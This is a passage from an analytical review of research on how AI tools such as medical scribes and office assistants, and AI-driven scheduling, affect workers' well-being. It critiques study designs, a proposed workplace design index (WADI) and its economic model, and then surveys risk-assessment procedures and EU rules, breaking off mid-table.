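Chowdhury and colleagues found that burnout fell with both products, with no meaningful difference between them. Everyone in the trial had a scribe and only the order of the products was randomised, so the fall in burnout is a before-and-after comparison, although the review *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* lists it among the randomised evidence that scribes reduce burnout. Many other studies also have no control group. One of them, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, found that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. Doctors may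 volunteer for such a study when they are particularly worn out, and some would have recovered anyway. The UCLA and Wisconsin trials are more convincing because doctors with the tool did better than colleagues who worked through the same weeks without it.

The trials still have weaknesses. The Wisconsin trial included only practitioners who were willing to use the tool, so its results may not apply to doctors whose employers require it. Everyone also knew who had the tool, and doctors still waiting for it may have rated their work more harshly because they felt left out. However, the effect in Wisconsin did not noticeably grow or fade during the trial, so novelty alone is unlikely to explain it.

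*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) combined three studies and found an average fall in exhaustion of 0.35 points (95% interval −0.58 to −0.12). The prediction interval, which estimates the change a new hospital could expect, runs from −1.03 to +0.33, so the next hospital might see no benefit. The average also combines different tools and measures. One of the three studies concerned a GPT-4 tool for managing doctors' inboxes rather than a scribe, and the Wisconsin score mixes exhaustion with disengagement. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on burnout as low.

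### Time saved is not the whole explanation

Doctors may feel better for reasons other than spending less time typing. In the UCLA trial, Nabla cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while DAX made no detectable difference (−1.7%, with an interval from −9.4% to +5.9%). Yet exhaustion fell at least as much with DAX as with Nabla.

Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a larger study, of over 1,800 clinicians who adopted scribes and 6,770 who did not. The adopters spent 16 minutes less a day on documentation, but about as long as the others on records outside working hours. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author, thinks savings of this size are unlikely to fully account for the fall in burnout that other studies report. In Wisconsin, work outside working hours fell by half an hour a day, but when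 the researchers left out the highest 3% of daily observations, the fall shrank to 0.19 hours (about 11 minutes) and was no longer statistically significant.

In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a study based on observation and interviews, doctors described a different benefit. They said they no longer had to take notes while also looking up records and ordering medication. One called having a single mental task at a time "such a relief". If this is the main benefit, software that turned a doctor's dictation into a note at the end of the day might save as many minutes as a tool that listens during the visit, but relieve her much less. A trial could compare the two.

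A measure of mental load taken straight after a clinic session suits that question better than a burnout scale. *Impact of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Cognitive Load* used such a measure with 40 clinicians, who each worked one session with Abridge and one without it, in random order. After each session they rated effort, mental demand and time pressure. Gong and colleagues report that the combined score fell from 221 without Abridge to 118 with it. They call this a 60.7% fall, but the two scores give 47%. Either figure is striking, though it comes from a single session with a new tool.

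Medical AI tools other than scribes have had different effects. Gong and colleagues include a study of AI alerts for sepsis in a children's emergency department, where the workload score rose from 43 to 57. Unlike a scribe, which takes over a task doctors would otherwise do, an alert gives them something more to judge. In another study they include, radiologists' reading time for prostate scans rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, with no significant change in workload.

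Doctors have to check an AI scribe's drafts too. Physicians in the UCLA trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". Gong and colleagues call checking AI output "verification burden", but none of the 21 studies they reviewed measured it with a validated scale. Yet a hospital could influence this burden, for example by choosing shorter notes or giving doctors time to read them.

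### Office assistants and the missing well-being question

The largest field experiment on office assistants recorded in detail how workers spent their time, but not how they felt. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, meetings and documents. The researchers then followed the workers for six months through Microsoft's software logs.

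Workers with access to the AI tool spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, including about 18 fewer minutes outside their regular hours. Their time in meetings did not change. Dillon and colleagues point out that people can change how they handle email on their own, but can shorten a meeting only if their coworkers agree.

Many workers rarely opened the tool, so the researchers also estimated its effect on people who used it in at least half of the weeks:

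effect of regular use = effect of access / increase in the share of regular users

The published figures imply that access raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points, which gives a saving of 1.29 / 0.36 = 3.6 hours a week for people who became regular users because they had access. This assumes that access had no effect on anyone else. If occasional users also saved some time, 3.6 hours is too high.

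Less email in the evening may be good for people, but the logs don't record whether they rested or did other work instead. A few questions on strain would have been easy to add. With about 3,570 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.07 standard deviations. The trials with doctors could not reliably detect a difference nearly that small. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) adds that most firms did not enter their highest-priority workers, because participants had only a 50% chance of getting a licence.

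How a firm rolls out an AI tool may affect how much its workers use it. In the experiment, average use ranged from 6.3% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. A worker's firm explained 25.6% of the variation in use, while her previous use of email, meetings and documents explained 11.8%. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training or management caused the differences between firms, but they had no record of either.

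They also cite a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers on AI and materials scientists, which is sometimes quoted for its findings on job satisfaction. MIT disowned the paper in 2025, so its results deserve no weight.

### Eight months inside a technology company

Close observation can reveal changes that survey designers did not think to ask about. *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026) reports on a US technology company with about 200 employees. The study ran from April to December 2025, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). In an interview with Laura Counts of UC Berkeley's business school, Ye said she was regularly on site, attended meetings, and conducted more than 40 interviews about how people's work had changed.

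Employees worked faster, took on more kinds of tasks and spread their work over more of the day. Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) describes product designers who began writing code, for example. People sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, and some kept several AI agents running while they did something else. The company had not required anyone to use AI.

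These employees lost their pauses, as the call-centre agents did when their "ready" button disappeared, but in this case no software took the pauses away. Many of the questionnaires described earlier would not detect this loss. An employee who chooses to write prompts over lunch can truthfully say that she decides when to take a break and that no app sets her schedule, so her autonomy scores would stay high even as her working day filled up.

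When people are asked also affects their answers. Ye found that people spoke of momentum and new abilities when they described particular moments with AI, but some felt busier and more stretched when they looked back over their work as a whole. A survey taken right after a task could therefore make the effects look too positive, as in the experiment on copying from AI.

The Copilot experiment found less email outside regular hours, while Ranganathan and Ye found more work in the evenings. Both results can be right, because an evening prompt to a coding tool would not appear in an email log, and the tools of 2025 could do much more unattended than the early Copilot. The company may also have been having a busy year. Ranganathan and Ye had no comparison group and reported no well-being scores, so their study is better evidence of how AI can intensify work than of how often it does.

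Ye recommends an "AI practice" in which teams pause before major decisions, deal with non-urgent AI output in batches and protect time for talking to each other. She also warns that managers may come to expect the extra output, which would turn a voluntary effort into a requirement. No trial has tested any of these suggestions yet, but a company could easily test batching. It could hold back AI notifications until fixed times for a randomly chosen half of its teams, then compare strain and evening work between the two groups after two months.

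### Changing the rules of a schedule

Researchers have run that kind of test on work schedules. The two studies below examine rules that an employer could build into AI scheduling software, though neither study is about AI.

*Stable Scheduling Study Health Outcomes Report* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment at the clothing retailer Gap. Randomly chosen stores adopted a package of measures to make hourly workers' shifts more consistent and predictable and to give workers more say in them. Beforehand, workers slept an average of 6.2 hours on workdays and 7.9 on days off, and 47% said their schedule interfered with their sleep. The package improved workers' ratings of their sleep quality by 6–8%, but the evidence that it reduced stress was mixed.

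Williams and colleagues suggest that the package had few effects because it made schedules only a little more stable. Small differences could also be expected because, after an early stage of the study, Gap ended on-call shifts and gave workers more notice of their schedules at all its stores. Workers had welcomed both changes, but the experiment could not measure their effects because the comparison stores had them too.

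The researchers also found that swings in customer demand accounted for only 30% of the variation in staffing hours. Even an AI scheduler that predicted demand perfectly would not affect the other causes.

Seattle's 2017 scheduling law is a test of a bigger change. It required large employers in retail and food service to give two weeks' notice of schedules, among other things. Harknett, Schneider and Irwin's *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty* found that the law made workers sleep better and feel happier, but no less distressed. The share reporting good sleep rose by 11 percentage points and overall happiness by 7 points, according to Equitable Growth's *New study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The U.S. Department of Labor's review, published under the same title as the study, classes it as non-experimental because it compares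 Seattle's workers with similar workers in other places. If something else improved in Seattle at the same time, such as wages, the estimated effects of the law would include the effects of that change.

Sleep improved in both studies, while the results for stress and distress were mixed or absent. Shift start times affect sleep more directly than they affect distress, so an employer who tests a new scheduling rule should measure sleep.

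These studies are more useful for design decisions than the trials of scribes, because the researchers compared different rules rather than work with and without a tool. But each study changed several rules at once, so a manager who can change only one still does not know whether to choose longer notice, steadier hours or more say over shifts.

### Finding the feature or rule responsible

A trial that compares a tool with no tool cannot show which part of the change affected well-being. A doctor who receives an AI scribe gets software that listens, a draft she has to check, some training, and perhaps a manager who wants to fill the time she saves. If her exhaustion falls, any of these could have helped, and one of them could have reduced the benefit. A larger trial of the same kind would measure the total effect more precisely but could not separate the effects of each part.

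The total also depends on what the tool replaces. Most practitioners in the Wisconsin trial typed their own notes beforehand, but 12 of the 66 had used scribes. Since then, the health system has cut the number of practitioners with virtual scribes from 250 to 35 and saved $4.4 million. Doctors who lose a good human scribe may feel differently about AI from doctors who never had one. In an emergency department described in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, doctors using an AI scribe spent 4.3 minutes in the notes per adult patient, compared with 1.8 minutes for doctors using a human scribe. That study did not measure the doctors' satisfaction.

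Comparing products helps a little in judging design choices. In the UCLA trial, exhaustion was 0.09 points lower with DAX than with Nabla, but the margin of error was about 0.24 points either way. Chowdhury and colleagues detected differences between their two products in satisfaction and time, with product B users spending about three minutes less a day in notes. Even if one product were clearly better, the comparison would not show which feature was responsible, because two products differ in their drafts, layout, speed and much else. Researchers would learn more by changing one setting in a single product, such as whether the draft appears during the visit or after the clinic closes.

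An ordinary phased rollout varies only when people start. With a small change, it can also test a rule. In this invented example, a health system gives an AI scribe to three randomly chosen groups of clinics. Some clinics must fill the saved time with extra appointments. Exhaustion is measured on a scale from 1 to 5, and all three groups start at 2.6.

| Clinics | Weeks 1–6 | Weeks 7–12 | Exhaustion in week 12 | Weeks 13–18 |
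|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | No scribe | Scribe, same appointments | 2.1 | Scribe, extra appointments |
| Group 2 | No scribe | Scribe, extra appointments | 2.5 | Scribe, same appointments |
| Group 3 | No scribe | No scribe | 2.6 | Scribe, same appointments |

The scribe lowers exhaustion by 0.5 points where the number of appointments stays the same and by 0.1 points where it rises. A trial that recorded only who had the scribe would show only the average reduction, 0.3 points, and the health system would not learn that its appointment rule had cancelled most of the benefit. When Groups 1 and 2 swap appointment rules in week 13, the researchers can check whether the difference in exhaustion follows the rule rather than the group. The health system needs many clinics for this comparison because doctors in the same clinic share a manager and a waiting room.

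In a staged rollout, the order in which people start has to be random. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) followed a staged rollout for 13 months, but it was a retrospective study of records showing who had used the tool and how long documentation took. Software can also change during a trial because, as Afshar and Baumann warn, the vendor controls the scribe and can update it without notice. Afshar and Baumann checked usage and documentation data every two weeks for sudden shifts. A dated list of updates from the vendor would make such shifts easier to explain.

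Usage logs can show who uses a tool, how often and for what. In the UCLA trial, doctors used DAX in 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%, so the results reflect occasional use more than a complete change in how they worked. Several studies find larger benefits among heavy users. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes one in which burnout did not change overall, but clinicians who used DAX in more than 60% of visits were less disengaged than the others (−2.1 points, interval −3.8 to −0.4).

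Heavy users choose to use the tool often, just as the AI users in the surveys chose to use AI, and doctors also choose when to use it. The results for heavy users therefore don't show that a hospital should push everyone to use the tool more. At another emergency department, the top 10% of users accounted for 70.5% of the visits with an AI scribe, and doctors used it more for less urgent patients and for those who did not need an interpreter. The cut-off for a heavy user is also a weakness, because researchers who choose it after seeing the data can pick the one that gives the best result. It ranges from 60% to 70% of notes across most studies, according to *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*.

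A hospital can avoid the bias that arises when doctors choose how much to use an AI scribe by randomly offering some of them extra training. If those doctors then use the scribe more than their colleagues and become less exhausted, the hospital can attribute both changes to the training, which it already knows how to repeat.

Logs could also provide the missing data on how doctors check drafts, by recording how long they spend on each one and how much they change. But collecting this data is a form of monitoring, which might discourage corrections, as in the invented example of the support agents. A hospital could follow Microsoft's researchers, who analysed only patterns across many workers and did not see the content of anyone's work.

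## A proposed index that scores workplace design and well-being together

Usage logs record what people do with an AI tool and questionnaires record how they feel, but few studies combine either with data on the employer's rules. In April 2026, Cristian Espinal Maya proposed the Workplace Augmentation Design Index (WADI), a questionnaire that would cover both rules and feelings, in the working paper *From Automation to Augmentation*. The paper criticizes existing scales for measuring outcomes without the design choices that produce them.

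Espinal Maya compares WADI with six other instruments, but not with the AMQ or COMAMA, the algorithmic management questionnaires that already cover what software does.

### What a selection of 120 papers can show

Espinal Maya bases the criticism partly on a review of research. Five searches of Scopus, a database of academic publications, produced 6,096 unique records. Screening by document type, topic and relevance left 3,369, and Espinal Maya kept the 120 that scored highest on a set of 24 relevance patterns.

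| Dimension | What it covers | Papers | Share of the 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosocial work environment | Stress, autonomy, meaning, surveillance | 87 | 73% |
| Learning loops | Whether people and AI improve through each other's corrections | 22 | 18% |
| AI interface | Whether workers can follow the AI's reasoning and override it | 17 | 14% |
| Decision authority | Who may act on the AI's output or reject it | 14 | 12% |
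| Task division | Which parts of the work go to people and which to AI | 4 | 3% |

The shares total more than 100% because a paper can count towards several dimensions. Espinal Maya concludes that researchers have studied outcomes at length and neglected the design choices behind them.

Espinal Maya's selection method could have produced much of this pattern. Papers scored higher if they dealt directly with the five dimensions, had many citations, appeared in more than one search or dated from 2024 to 2026. A little-cited study of how one bank divides work between clerks and an AI system could therefore be left out in favor of a widely cited essay on Industry 5.0, the European Commission's term for manufacturing that puts workers' needs first. Of the 120 papers, 77 discuss Industry 5.0 or Society 5.0, a similar idea from the Japanese government.

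The five searches were also uneven. Of the 6,339 records found before duplicates were removed, the search on psychosocial topics and AI returned 2,985 (47%) and the one on decision authority returned 710 (11%). The other three covered Society 5.0 and the workplace, AI and productivity, and measuring instruments. No search was specifically for task division, so finding only four papers on it is weak evidence that few exist. Espinal Maya describes field studies of knowledge work in service industries as scarce, but the screening excluded clinical trials, which may have removed the randomised trials of AI scribes.

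A different selection of articles can give the opposite result. *Human-centred AI in industry 5.0*, a 2024 review of 67 articles by Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues, found that psychosocial topics such as trust, autonomy, motivation and stress were underrepresented. Both counts may be accurate for the articles chosen, but they don't estimate how much research exists on each topic.

### What the index asks

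WADI has 36 items, most of them answered on a seven-point scale. A senior manager and three to five workers in each firm fill it in.

| Dimension | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI interface | 8 | "I can easily override or modify AI outputs" |
| Decision authority | 8 | "Frontline workers can act on AI recommendations without supervisor approval" |
| Task division | 7 | "When working with AI, I can see the end result of my work" |
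| Learning loops | 7 | "Workers systematically review and correct AI outputs" |
| Psychosocial work environment | 6 | "AI increases my freedom to decide how to do my work" |

The first two examples are close to design decisions. If call-centre agents disagree with the statement that they can override the AI, the company can check its settings and rules. Another item is whether the organisation has a body for governing AI that includes workers' representatives. A manager can answer that as a matter of fact.

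The index's best feature is that it surveys managers as well as workers, because official rules and daily practice can differ. For example, an insurance company may allow claims handlers to reject an AI recommendation but require a two-page justification each time. The manager would report that handlers have the authority to reject recommendations, while the handlers might report that in practice they do not.

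### Scoring a disagreement

Researchers first standardise the answers to each item by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so a score of 0 is average for the sample and 1 is one standard deviation above average. They then average the items in each dimension. Where managers and workers answer the same items, as they do for decision authority, each group's answers count for half.

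Suppose the insurance company's managers score 0.8 on decision authority and its workers score −0.4:

dimension score = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.2

authority gap = |0.8 − (−0.4)| = 1.2

The company looks slightly better than average on the dimension score. A second company where managers and workers both score 0.2 gets the same result, but its gap is 0. The gap is more useful than the score for deciding what to investigate. The first company should find out why its handlers don't use the authority they have on paper, while the second has no such disagreement to resolve.

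The formula uses the absolute difference, however, so the gap would also be 1.2 if the workers scored 0.8 and the managers −0.4. In that company, staff may be quietly ignoring a rule that they must follow the AI. Espinal Maya interprets a large gap as "paper authority", which would be wrong here. Publishing both scores would avoid this mistake.

Three to five workers is also a very small sample. If individual scores within a company have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average of four workers has a margin of error of about 0.8. A measured gap of 1.2 could then reflect a true gap of anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.0, even if the managers' score were exact.

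The gap also depends on how researchers standardise the ratings. For example, managers everywhere might rate workers' authority at about 6 out of 7 while workers rate it at about 4. If researchers standardise the two groups separately, both average 0, and a typical company appears to have no gap. Standardising them together would preserve the two-point disagreement.

Standardised scores also cause a problem for Espinal Maya's plans to have firms repeat the index every year and to write minimum scores into collective agreements. If every company gave its workers more authority and researchers standardised each year's answers separately, the average score would still be 0. An agreement could instead set a minimum on the original seven-point scale or, better still, require a specific right, such as the right to reject a recommendation without a supervisor's approval.

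### The design multiplier

Espinal Maya also presents an economic model of why design matters. It builds on a companion paper, *Augmented Human Capital* (2026), which separates routine mental skills from "augmentable" ones such as contextual judgment and ethical reasoning. In the model, AI makes workers with augmentable skills more productive by a factor that depends on both the technology and the workplace:

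φ(D, W) = φ₀(D) × g(W, Hᴬ)

Here D is the amount of AI a firm has, W is its five dimensions of design, and Hᴬ is its workers' augmentable skill. The first factor, φ₀, is what the technology could contribute, and the design multiplier, g, is how much of that potential the workplace realises. A workplace designed around automation is the benchmark, with a multiplier of 1.

For example, two firms might buy the same system, with a potential factor of 1.4. If one firm's workplace is badly designed and has a multiplier of 0.8, its result is 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12. If the other's multiplier is 1.2, its result is 1.68. It is plausible that the same AI can be worth much more to one firm than to another, as the formula implies, but nobody has estimated g for a real company.

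Its main properties are assumptions:

- Improving any of the five dimensions raises the multiplier.
- Each further improvement in a dimension adds less than the one before.
- Improvements in some pairs of dimensions reinforce each other.
- Improvements are worth more where workers have more augmentable skill.

Espinal Maya derives a threshold from assumptions like these and others about costs. If the augmentable share of workers' skill is above the threshold, a firm makes the most profit with a design better than the benchmark on all five dimensions, which the working paper calls human-centric. Where routine skills dominate, profit is highest with a design worse than the benchmark. These results are derived from the assumptions, so they cannot be evidence for them.

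The formal definition of "human-centric" does not separate good workplaces from bad ones. It requires that improving any dimension would raise the multiplier, but the first assumption makes that true of every workplace, so even a warehouse that times its workers' every movement would qualify. The later proofs use a different test, whether the design beats the benchmark, which does distinguish between workplaces.

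Two of the mathematical arguments also need correcting. The multiplier is supposed to rise from a fixed minimum to exactly 1 at the benchmark, whatever the workers' skills, but also to rise more steeply at every point for skilled workers. Both cannot be true, because a curve that is steeper at every point rises further over the same distance. Letting the minimum depend on skill would solve the problem. The other argument is a proof concerning an "automation trap", in which poor design and low skills sustain each other. It relies on the claim that a curve that starts above zero, falls, rises and finally falls below zero must cross zero at least three times. But if the first dip stays above zero, the curve crosses only once and there is no trap.

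The model is also about profit, which may not coincide with well-being. The psychosocial environment is one of its five dimensions, so its recommendations for a firm with mostly routine work include a psychosocial environment below the benchmark. Many call centres could fall into this group. Espinal Maya recognises part of this problem and argues for public subsidies, because firms do not bear all the healthcare costs of stressful work. But a company that wanted to protect its staff would need to measure harm to them regardless of how that harm affects profit.

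### Innovation in Colombia before generative AI

Espinal Maya has no WADI scores and instead tests part of the model with surveys by Colombia's national statistics agency. The manufacturing survey covers 6,799 establishments in 2019–2020, but the public data are sector averages, and the main regression has only 44 sectors. That regression relates the share of firms that innovate to investment in technology and to a score for management practices.

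The management score is a proxy for workplace design, and for decision authority in particular. Its four parts are performance indicators, production targets, bonuses and promotion on merit. These are an odd proxy for workers' authority, because a call centre could score well on the first three by measuring every call, setting hourly targets and paying bonuses for meeting them, even if its agents had to follow every instruction the AI gave.

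The interaction between management and technology has a coefficient of 0.304 (p = 0.005). The working paper translates this into a 30% larger effect on innovation where management is good, but the regression implies something else:

effect of technology investment = −0.152 + 0.304 × management score

Investment is measured on a logarithmic scale, so the figures here are for a doubling of investment per worker. In the best-managed quarter of sectors, where the management score averages 0.632, a doubling goes with a share of innovating firms that is about 2.8 percentage points higher. In the worst-managed quarter, where the score averages 0.373, a doubling goes with a share about 2.7 points lower. For an average sector, the difference is almost zero. Well-managed sectors may use technology better, or they may differ in other ways, such as exports or competition. In services, with only 18 sectors,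 the interaction between investment and management was smaller (0.132) and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Espinal Maya acknowledges that the data predate generative AI, cover technology in general and provide only indirect measures of the five dimensions. They also contain no measure of stress, satisfaction or any other aspect of well-being. At most, they support the idea that technology benefits some organisations more than others.

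### Psychosocial conditions as both cause and effect

Espinal Maya describes WADI as combining causes, in the first four dimensions, with their effect in the fifth. In the formula, however, all five are inputs that a firm chooses and pays for separately, so it could improve the psychosocial environment without changing the other four. No equation connects interfaces, authority, task division or learning loops to how workers fare, although that connection is the reason for the index.

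The model would need another equation, in which well-being depends on the four design dimensions and on other causes such as pay, staffing and supervisors. Well-being could also affect productivity, since exhausted people probably get less out of AI. Well-being can reasonably be both an effect and a cause, but a study has to measure it separately and at suitable times to distinguish the two.

The six psychosocial items make that difficult because they mix different steps. "AI increases my freedom to decide how to do my work" is about a work characteristic and already includes AI as the cause. "AI is used to support me, not to monitor my performance" is about the purpose of the system, and it is hard to answer when a system does both. "I worry AI could replace my job" is a fear about the future. Six items can hardly cover both job insecurity and the seven topics that the working paper lists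 for this dimension, which include stress, meaning and social connection.

Averaging the five dimensions into a total adds to the confusion. A company that scores 0.5 on each of the four design dimensions and −1.0 on the psychosocial environment gets a total of 0.2, the same as a company that scores 0.2 on everything. The first company is more interesting because its workers are doing badly despite apparently good design, but the total doesn't show this.

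One possible reason is that the design dimensions omit something important, since the topics listed for them include neither pace nor breaks. The call-centre agents who lost their "ready" button might be able to see the AI's reasoning, reject its suggestions and correct its mistakes, so the centre could score well on design while its agents grew more exhausted. COMAMA has gaps too, but it covers breaks.

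A higher design score may also sometimes mean harder work. For example, a workplace scores better on learning loops if AI outputs are systematically reviewed and corrected. For doctors who check an AI scribe's drafts between appointments, this is an extra demand unless they get time for it. The index could include an item on whether they do.

Measuring workplace design and well-being in one questionnaire does not show that one affects the other. As in the surveys of AI use, a person's mood can affect all their answers, and companies with different rules may also differ in pay. Because WADI surveys both managers and workers, researchers could reduce the effect of mood by comparing managers' reports of the rules with workers' reports of their well-being. They could not do this if they averaged the two groups' answers first. Even with this comparison, differences in pay could explain differences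 in well-being.

### The argument for starting with decision authority

Espinal Maya advises firms to start by giving workers more authority to use their own judgment alongside AI, and calls this decision authority the "binding constraint". One reason Espinal Maya gives is that decision authority has the thinnest evidence. But a shortage of studies does not make a factor important, and Espinal Maya counts even fewer studies of task division. The model predicts that decision authority will have the largest effect on productivity. The working paper presents this prediction as "the headline result", although testing it requires scores that do not yet exist.

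Espinal Maya's strongest empirical support is supposed to be a study of AI in manufacturing, which found that workers' control over decisions was the best predictor of their well-being. But the cited article, by Parker and Grote, is a conceptual research agenda and contains no such study. Espinal Maya probably meant an experiment on a very similar subject. Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding worker psychosocial well-being in the age of AI*, compared fully and partly automated AI decision support in an error-detection task. Their results suggest that some automation of decisions can improve meaningfulness, feelings of autonomy and competence, motivation and engagement, but these benefits can decline past a certain point. They recommend systems that let employees confirm or override the AI's choice.

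This is relevant evidence for override rights, and the researchers controlled the design difference. But it does not support the ranking, because comparing two levels of automation cannot show that control matters more than a clear interface or a sensible division of tasks.

Several other references look wrong. The working paper credits Parker and Grote with showing that algorithms act as designers of work, but Parent-Rocheleau and Parker (2022) made that argument in *Algorithms as work designers*. It attributes *Is Industry 5.0 a Human-Centred Approach?*, a review by Alves, Lima and Gaspar (2023), to Grabowska and colleagues. For a finding about AI's "dual impact" on well-being, it cites a general 2017 article on the job demands-resources model. A 16-item technostress scale described as "adapted for AI contexts" is about everyday life, according to its title. The reference for the most-cited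 paper in the review, with 647 citations, leads to a 2026 working paper by Espinal Maya. The well-being scale also cannot be traced.

Some of these may be simple numbering errors, with real studies behind them. They still matter because Espinal Maya defends the items by tracing each one to a theory, to at least one paper in the review and, where possible, to an existing instrument. For the item on acting without a supervisor's approval, Espinal Maya counts three supporting papers, but two are the same article by Parker and Grote, cited for findings that it does not report. The item may still be good, but it needs support from a corrected list of sources and from testing.

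### The validation plan

Espinal Maya states plainly that WADI had not been used in the field when the working paper appeared. No published results from it, and no replies to the proposal, seem to have followed by December 2026. The plan for testing it is more thorough than what many of the newer AI scales have gone through:

| Stage | Who takes part | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | 8–10 experts | Revise or drop items that fall below 0.78 on an index of relevance |
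| Interviews | Managers and workers at 10 firms | Find out whether people understand the items as intended |
| Pilot | 30 firms, surveyed twice, two weeks apart | Alpha and stability over time both above 0.70 |
| Full survey | At least 200 firms | Five factors, with a CFI above 0.90 and an RMSEA below 0.08 |
| Prediction | Firms with data on revenue | Whether scores explain revenue per worker beyond technology and skills |

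The interviews could reveal, for example, that managers count the payroll software as "AI" while workers think only of a chatbot. The repeat survey would show whether scores are stable when nothing has changed, which has been shown for few of the AI scales. Espinal Maya also plans to compare the psychosocial items with COPSOQ and to check that the index differs from a measure of how digital a firm is.

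Espinal Maya cut a pool of 64 items to 36 before the planned expert review and pilot, so any gap the cut created will be hard to detect later. It would be better to give the experts and pilot firms all 64 items and use their answers to decide which to keep. The working paper says that preliminary cognitive testing informed the cut, but it also says that nobody has tested the instrument with actual respondents, so it is unclear what that testing involved.

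The plan tests measurement invariance only between countries. It also needs to test invariance between managers and workers, because the authority gap compares their scores. A manager may take "real authority" to mean that no rule forbids overriding the AI, while a worker may think of what happened to the last colleague who overrode it. Part of the gap would then come from the two groups reading the wording differently.

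The final stage tests whether WADI predicts revenue. To test the link with workers' well-being, researchers would have to follow a change in design, and Parker and Grote call for more intervention studies of this kind. The pilot could include one at little extra cost. After the two surveys, half of the 30 firms, chosen at random, could let workers reject AI recommendations without approval, and the others could make the same change three months later. If the index works, workers' scores on decision authority should rise in the first group and stay about the same in the second during those three months. Adding the WHO-5, which doesn't mention AI, would allow a separate check on well-being, although a study of 30 firms could probably detect only a large effect.

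## Workplace risk assessments and the law behind them

Employers can look for the cause of a bad score before a validated index is available. Occupational health specialists use general questionnaires to find which part of an organisation has a problem, then ask the people who work there what is causing it. Many countries already require employers to assess risks to workers' health, and some newer laws explicitly apply that duty to AI.

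### From a low score to a cause

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publishes a procedure of this kind called the Management Standards. Its free questionnaire has 35 items on demands, control, support, relationships, role and change. The six items on control include "I can decide when to take a break" and "I have a say in my own work speed". Three items cover how managers handle change, so a badly run AI rollout could lower the change score even if the system itself did no harm.

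Suppose the company whose call-centre agents lost the pause between calls follows the procedure. The scores are invented and run from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

1. The company surveys every unit and looks at the results separately. The call centre averages 2.6 for control, against 3.4 for the average unit.
2. It compares the scores with the HSE's figures from other organisations. The call centre is in the lowest fifth, which the HSE treats as a sign that the employer should act urgently.
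3. Small groups of agents discuss the result without their manager. They explain that the next call now connects as soon as the last one ends.
4. The company sets the tool to wait thirty seconds between calls.
5. Six months later, it repeats the survey.

The design decision emerges only in the third step, the discussion. The company used the questionnaire to decide where to hold that discussion, and the questionnaire didn't need to mention AI to be useful for this. This weakens the complaint that existing scales leave out design choices, at least for employers who hold the discussion. Many stop at the second step, with a chart of red and green boxes.

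However, agents can report only what they notice. If the tool also sends the angriest callers to the agents with the best ratings, those agents may attribute their exhaustion to bad luck. Whoever configured the tool should therefore give the groups a list of its settings and the dates on which they changed. The dates can also help identify cases where a group blames the software for a problem that began with a staffing cut.

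The last step can make a useless change look successful. An unusually low score is usually low partly by chance, so it tends to rise by the next survey whatever the company does:

expected second score = average + r × (first score − average)

If r, the correlation between units' scores in one survey and the next, is 0.7 and the average stays at 3.4, a call centre that scored 2.6 can expect to score 3.4 + 0.7 × (2.6 − 3.4) = 2.84 next time without any change to the tool. A rise from 2.6 to 2.8 would then be no evidence that restoring the pause helped. A company with two low-scoring call centres could restore the pause in one first and compare the two.

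The evidence on whether such projects improve well-being is mixed. Aust, Rugulies and colleagues (2010), in *When workplace interventions lead to negative effects*, followed seven hospital units that tried to improve their psychosocial working environment and seven that did not. Ratings got worse on six of 13 scales in the units that tried, and changed on two in the others. The units had not carried out much of what they planned, and staff who were promised improvements may have become more critical when few arrived. The researchers did not assign units at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

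Since 2015, Japanese law has required workplaces with at least 50 employees to offer a yearly stress questionnaire, but employers need only make an effort to analyse the results by group and improve conditions. *Effect of the National Stress Check Program on Mental Health among Workers in Japan* (Imamura and colleagues, 2018) found a small reduction in distress among workers who reported both receiving the questionnaire and seeing changes to their workplace. The questionnaire alone had no clear benefit.

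*How effective are organizational-level interventions* (Aust et al., 2023), a broader overview of research reviews, found strong evidence for changes to working time and moderate evidence for giving workers more influence over their tasks. Employers therefore have better grounds to expect a benefit from changing schedules than from surveying workers about them.

### What five texts require

A 1989 EU directive requires employers to assess risks to workers' health, prevent harm and consult staff. In principle, these duties cover AI scheduling software as well as noisy machines. But many countries' safety laws still concentrate on physical harm, according to *AI Systems at Work* (Karimova, 2026), a working paper for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour.

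The table compares five more recent texts. None of them prescribes a questionnaire, so an employer could use COPSOQ, the HSE's items or interviews.

| Text | Status | Features to examine | Workers' say | If there is harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | Binding; national laws due by 2 December 2026 | Automated monitoring and decisions | Consultation, with help from an expert | The platform must take protective measures |
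| EU AI Act | Binding; main employment rules delayed | Recruitment, task allocation, monitoring, evaluation | Information before use | The employer must suspend a system that presents a risk |
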